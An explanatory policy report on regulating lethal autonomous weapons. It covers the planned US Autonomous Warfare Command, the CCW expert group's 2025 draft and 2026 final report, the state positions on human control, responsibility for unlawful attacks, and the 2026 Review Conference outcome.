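The Department is building an organisation to use these weapons in large numbers. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons.

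A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its draft would permit a command for robotic and autonomous systems, while the Arms Control Association says the draft would require one. According to Vincent, the people who wrote the memo expect that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The plan could weaken one of the directive's checks. The directive mostly separates the services, which develop weapons, test them and certify operators, from the combatant commanders, who use them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so one headquarters might do all of this, under pressure to move quickly. Special Operations Command already has both roles under the directive, but the new command would extend the arrangement to far more autonomous weapons. Senior review would be the main outside check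 on the weapons that need it. Supervised defences and semi-autonomous drones are exempt from that review, so the command could be judging its own designs.

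## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense, while states meeting in Geneva have been looking for a standard that all of them could accept. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to discuss the subject, which led to informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the "rolling text" between rounds of talks. The group adopted its final report by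 consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report is not binding, but any party could have blocked it, so it shows what the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India were all willing to accept.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator has set the parameters of the target. Programming careful limits into a weapon therefore affects how well people control it, but not whether the text applies to it.

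The final definition depends on what a system is "capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates before the adoption that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. On that reading, a Patriot battery counts as an autonomous weapon even while its crew has it in semi-automatic mode. The chair also distinguished between attackers picking out a particular formation and a weapon choosing targets within a class. US policy makes a similar distinction, and the tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives are just as hard to classify under either.

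In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari worries about how the text applies to networked weapons. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends a missile battery data the battery can do without. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find the target in the morning and a different one in the afternoon, so the weapon has no fixed boundary. A state might have to legally review sensors it never thought of as weapons. The people responsible for identifying the target could change as often as the sensors do.

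### From the December draft to the September report

In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21 compared the final report with the chair's June 2026 draft and found that negotiators had removed many of the draft's safeguards. Most of those safeguards were already in the December draft.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Final report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
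| The human part | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Limits set beforehand | Types of target, duration, area, number of engagements | Number of engagements dropped |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Dropped |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Human authorisation dropped |
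| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to disable itself | Probably kept |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | States do not make, buy or transfer them | Dropped |
| Legal reviews | States "should" carry them out | Apparently "must" |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Kept, though the details may differ |

The fourth row is uncertain. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so a weaker clause on the subject may have survived. The seventh row also comes from Turkey's statement and suggests that the final text is not weaker everywhere.

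The deleted clause on unpredictable effects produced the sharpest legal argument. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information they have, not to foresee everything a weapon will do. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection and only reflected existing law. The wording of Additional Protocol I supports Israel, since Article 51 covers weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires and does not mention anticipating those effects. Austria's argument is stronger in substance, because it is hard to limit an effect that you cannot foresee. The deletion does not change the Protocol, but it removed the report's most direct statement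 about weapons whose effects their users cannot predict.

By June the text also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said nobody could expect absolute predictability from systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. According to 한겨레21, none of the four terms appears in the final report.

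### Limits set beforehand as a form of control

Both texts let people control a weapon by restricting it before launch. Under the December draft, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on targets, time, area and engagements. The draft gives no figures for these limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defended this in the September debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), saying that armed forces already take such measures and that the details will vary.

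The four limits protect against different failures. Suppose a weapon is set to attack armoured personnel carriers, but its classifier always mistakes one model of tractor for a carrier, and nobody knows about the fault. The weapon has an hour to search an area where eight of these tractors are working. A smaller area or a shorter mission would reduce the number of tractors it encounters, but the weapon could still attack every one it finds. A limit of two engagements would stop it after the second, and somebody could then inspect the wreckage before authorising more.

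That makes a limit on the number of engagements particularly useful against undiscovered errors. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to keep it. The argument for leaving it out was that "scale of operation" already covers it. Norway accepted this but pointed out that the text was supposed to give concrete guidance. A drone with one warhead can engage only once, so the omission matters most for guns and large swarms.

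Whether a limit on time is short enough depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose that something happens in an area about once a day, at random, that would make a planned attack unlawful, such as refugees arriving. The chance that it happens within t hours of the last human decision is

1 − e<sup>−t/24</sup>

| Time since the last human decision | Chance that the facts have changed |
|---|---|
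| 1 minute | 0.07% |
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 12 hours | 39% |

The same approval could be a sound judgement for the first hour and close to a guess by the twelfth.

### When somebody must be able to stop the attack

The December draft asks states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can call back by radio would satisfy the clause if it shut itself down after a set period.

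Ireland proposed a stricter requirement in September, that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway, which supported a version of the Irish wording, replied that it did not mean constant control, but that somebody must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. It based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians and therefore reassessment when circumstances change.

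Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who diligently checked everything before launch would have satisfied a duty of care, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

Singapore is right about a gun like Phalanx, whose crew can switch it off between attacks but cannot usefully intervene in the last mile of a missile's flight. Norway is right about a drone that searches for half a day. Neither an artillery shell nor a drone with no radio link can be recalled, but the shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the facts have little time to change. It would make sense to require a means of recall only for weapons that search for longer than a set period. The December draft lists time limits and deactivation side by side but does not connect them.

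### Why "control" moved in front of "human judgment"

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". The wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft, "human judgement and control" in the July draft of the report, and "control and human judgment" in the final report.

The United States had objected to the December phrase in an earlier round, saying that the term was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states understood it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It also opposed joining judgement and control in a single package. In September, Israel said its practical worry was that readers could take the combined phrase to mean that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate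 it.

Britain and Japan supported the new order too. Britain's reason was that armed forces control their weapons by many means, only some of them human. For example, a software boundary that stops a drone at the edge of its area is a measure of control, but the drone applies it by itself. In Britain's view, humans must make the legal judgement, and measures of control carry it out.

Opponents of changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" objected that "human" would no longer apply to "control". Pakistan said the new wording could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that people also set the software boundary, the target profile and the duration. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked delegates to attach "human" to both words. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and said that the old phrase was already a major concession. Greece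 and Canada also preferred the old order but were willing to accept the change.

Greece gave way because the next sentence in the chair's draft made clear that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". That sentence probably matters more than the word order. It also set the condition that people determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan feared that a determination made before launch would be enough, whatever happened next. Israel feared that the clause would require a person to make a determination for every use. Because the condition can be read in such different ways, a commander could not learn much from it about whether an approval given on Monday still counts on Wednesday.

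### The positions and their reasons

The ICRC, which has a formal role in promoting IHL, has the most detailed position in favour of new rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC told delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but it does not ask for a person to steer every weapon.

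It opposes targeting people because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to acquire these weapons. The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where there are few civilians, is perhaps the best counterexample to the first argument. But a sensor there could have trouble distinguishing a soldier crossing to defect from one crossing to attack.

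Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would address the problem of targets whose status changes. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective while they are aboard, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it. A tank remains a military objective, so permission given in advance to attack it would stay valid for much longer. The restriction would not help with misidentification, since a weapon limited to missiles could still mistake a Tornado aircraft for one. Attacking a rocket launcher parked beside a block of flats would also still raise the question of proportionality.

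Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility is only meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report fell short of the progress states had made but was still good enough as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

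The United States and Russia both say that existing law is enough, according to a March Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The American argument is more careful. The United States accepts a human role, which it calls "appropriate levels of human judgment", but fears that each state would interpret an undefined international standard differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing IHL requirements in detail and list measures that help to meet them. That is reasonable, but somewhat inconsistent with the American objection to the clause on unpredictable effects, which was an attempt to spell out an existing requirement.

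After the report's adoption, Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia also called human control important but said each state should decide its forms and methods. Under that approach, no state could say that another had chosen wrongly.

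Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It added that clauses with "must" only repeat obligations a state already has, and that Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, does not accept them as settled customary law. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. Other states do not have to share this reading, but anyone who later cites the report as proof of a common legal duty will have to address Turkey's statement to the contrary, made the same day.

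Britain, France and Germany take positions in the middle but differ on some points. Britain wants a framework that connects the law, the person who has to apply it and the measures that carry out that person's judgement. France thinks that judgement should be made case by case, and was among the states that said IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself. Since 2022, France and Germany have backed a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure, but the Franco-German ban mostly covers weapons whose use is already unlawful. This makes it easier for other governments to accept, but it adds less protection.

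### Who answers for an unlawful attack

The December draft affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it does not guarantee that a person can always be held legally responsible.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack military trucks of a listed model on a closed road until 18:00. Lawyers have approved the rule and the weapon has passed its tests. It then destroys a school bus that a local mechanic built on the chassis of the same model of truck.

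Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap consider each party who might be held responsible. The commander wanted to hit trucks, and the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. Command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, does not obviously apply either, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. The programmer wrote the code years earlier and had never heard of this road. The state can be responsible even if no one is criminally guilty, but only if it broke a rule, and the rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what people could reasonably have expected. If everyone took proper care, the bus may have been destroyed without any violation.

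Defenders of existing law have good replies to much of this. The commander decides to launch, so a court can judge that decision without treating the weapon as a subordinate. In the Galić case, the judges held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who knew about the converted buses and launched anyway might therefore be guilty, although the International Criminal Court's test is stricter. National military law can also punish negligence. Command responsibility still covers human subordinates, such as one who deliberately loads a target list full of civilian vehicles. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, including their decision to use the weapon.

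So the answer depends on what went wrong.

| Why the weapon hit the bus | Commander | Programmer or tester | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander knew about the buses and launched anyway | Possibly guilty of a war crime | Not responsible | Responsible |
| A military tester hid failed trials | Not guilty without a reason to doubt them | Liable under national law, and for a war crime only with the necessary intent or knowledge | Probably responsible |
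| The staff carelessly used an old map of closed roads | Perhaps a disciplinary offence | Not responsible | Probably responsible |
| Everyone took care and nobody could have foreseen it | Not responsible | Not responsible | Possibly not responsible |

The last row is a real gap, and the third is a gap in criminal punishment, but both can occur without autonomous weapons. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found violations of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict and disciplined 16 people, but it brought no criminal charges, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

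Autonomous weapons could still widen the gap, because they divide the relevant knowledge among more people. The tester knows about the classifier and the staff know about the road, but nobody knows both. However, if investigators establish why the first bus burned and tell every commander, the same error becomes foreseeable, and the next commander to use that rule on that kind of road belongs in the first row. The training and clear displays in the December draft have the same effect, because a commander who has learned what a weapon confuses cannot claim ignorance later.

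That process needs records, so losing the traceability clause matters. Moon Ah-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group that followed the September session, told 한겨레21 that the deletion weakens the basis for investigating accidents. Stop Killer Robots claims that responsibility requires meaningful control. This is persuasive for criminal guilt, since it would be unjust to punish a commander for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. But it is too strong for states, which can pay compensation for what their weapons do however little control anyone had. States could close much of the remaining gap by agreeing to pay for wrongful autonomous attacks regardless of fault, but the December draft contains no such rule.

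### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide what the group should do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

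That was not enough, because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding treaty within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Guardian's account attributes the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

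The parties agreed without a vote to give the experts two more years, with meetings in March and August 2027, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal force they left open. Some called this a collapse and others an advance, and both views have some merit. The group now has to draft the instrument itself, whereas its 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. But after two years of work the result could be only a political declaration, and any party can still block even that.

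In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) studied bargaining in the CCW talks and found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation, while weaker states form coalitions to increase their influence. Together, these patterns hinder the mutual concessions that consensus is supposed to encourage. The findings suggest that more time alone will not produce a treaty.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would have enough support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia, which voted against, would almost certainly stay out of such a treaty, and the United States probably would too. A treaty without them could set firm limits on targets, time and area, but it would not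 bind some of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.
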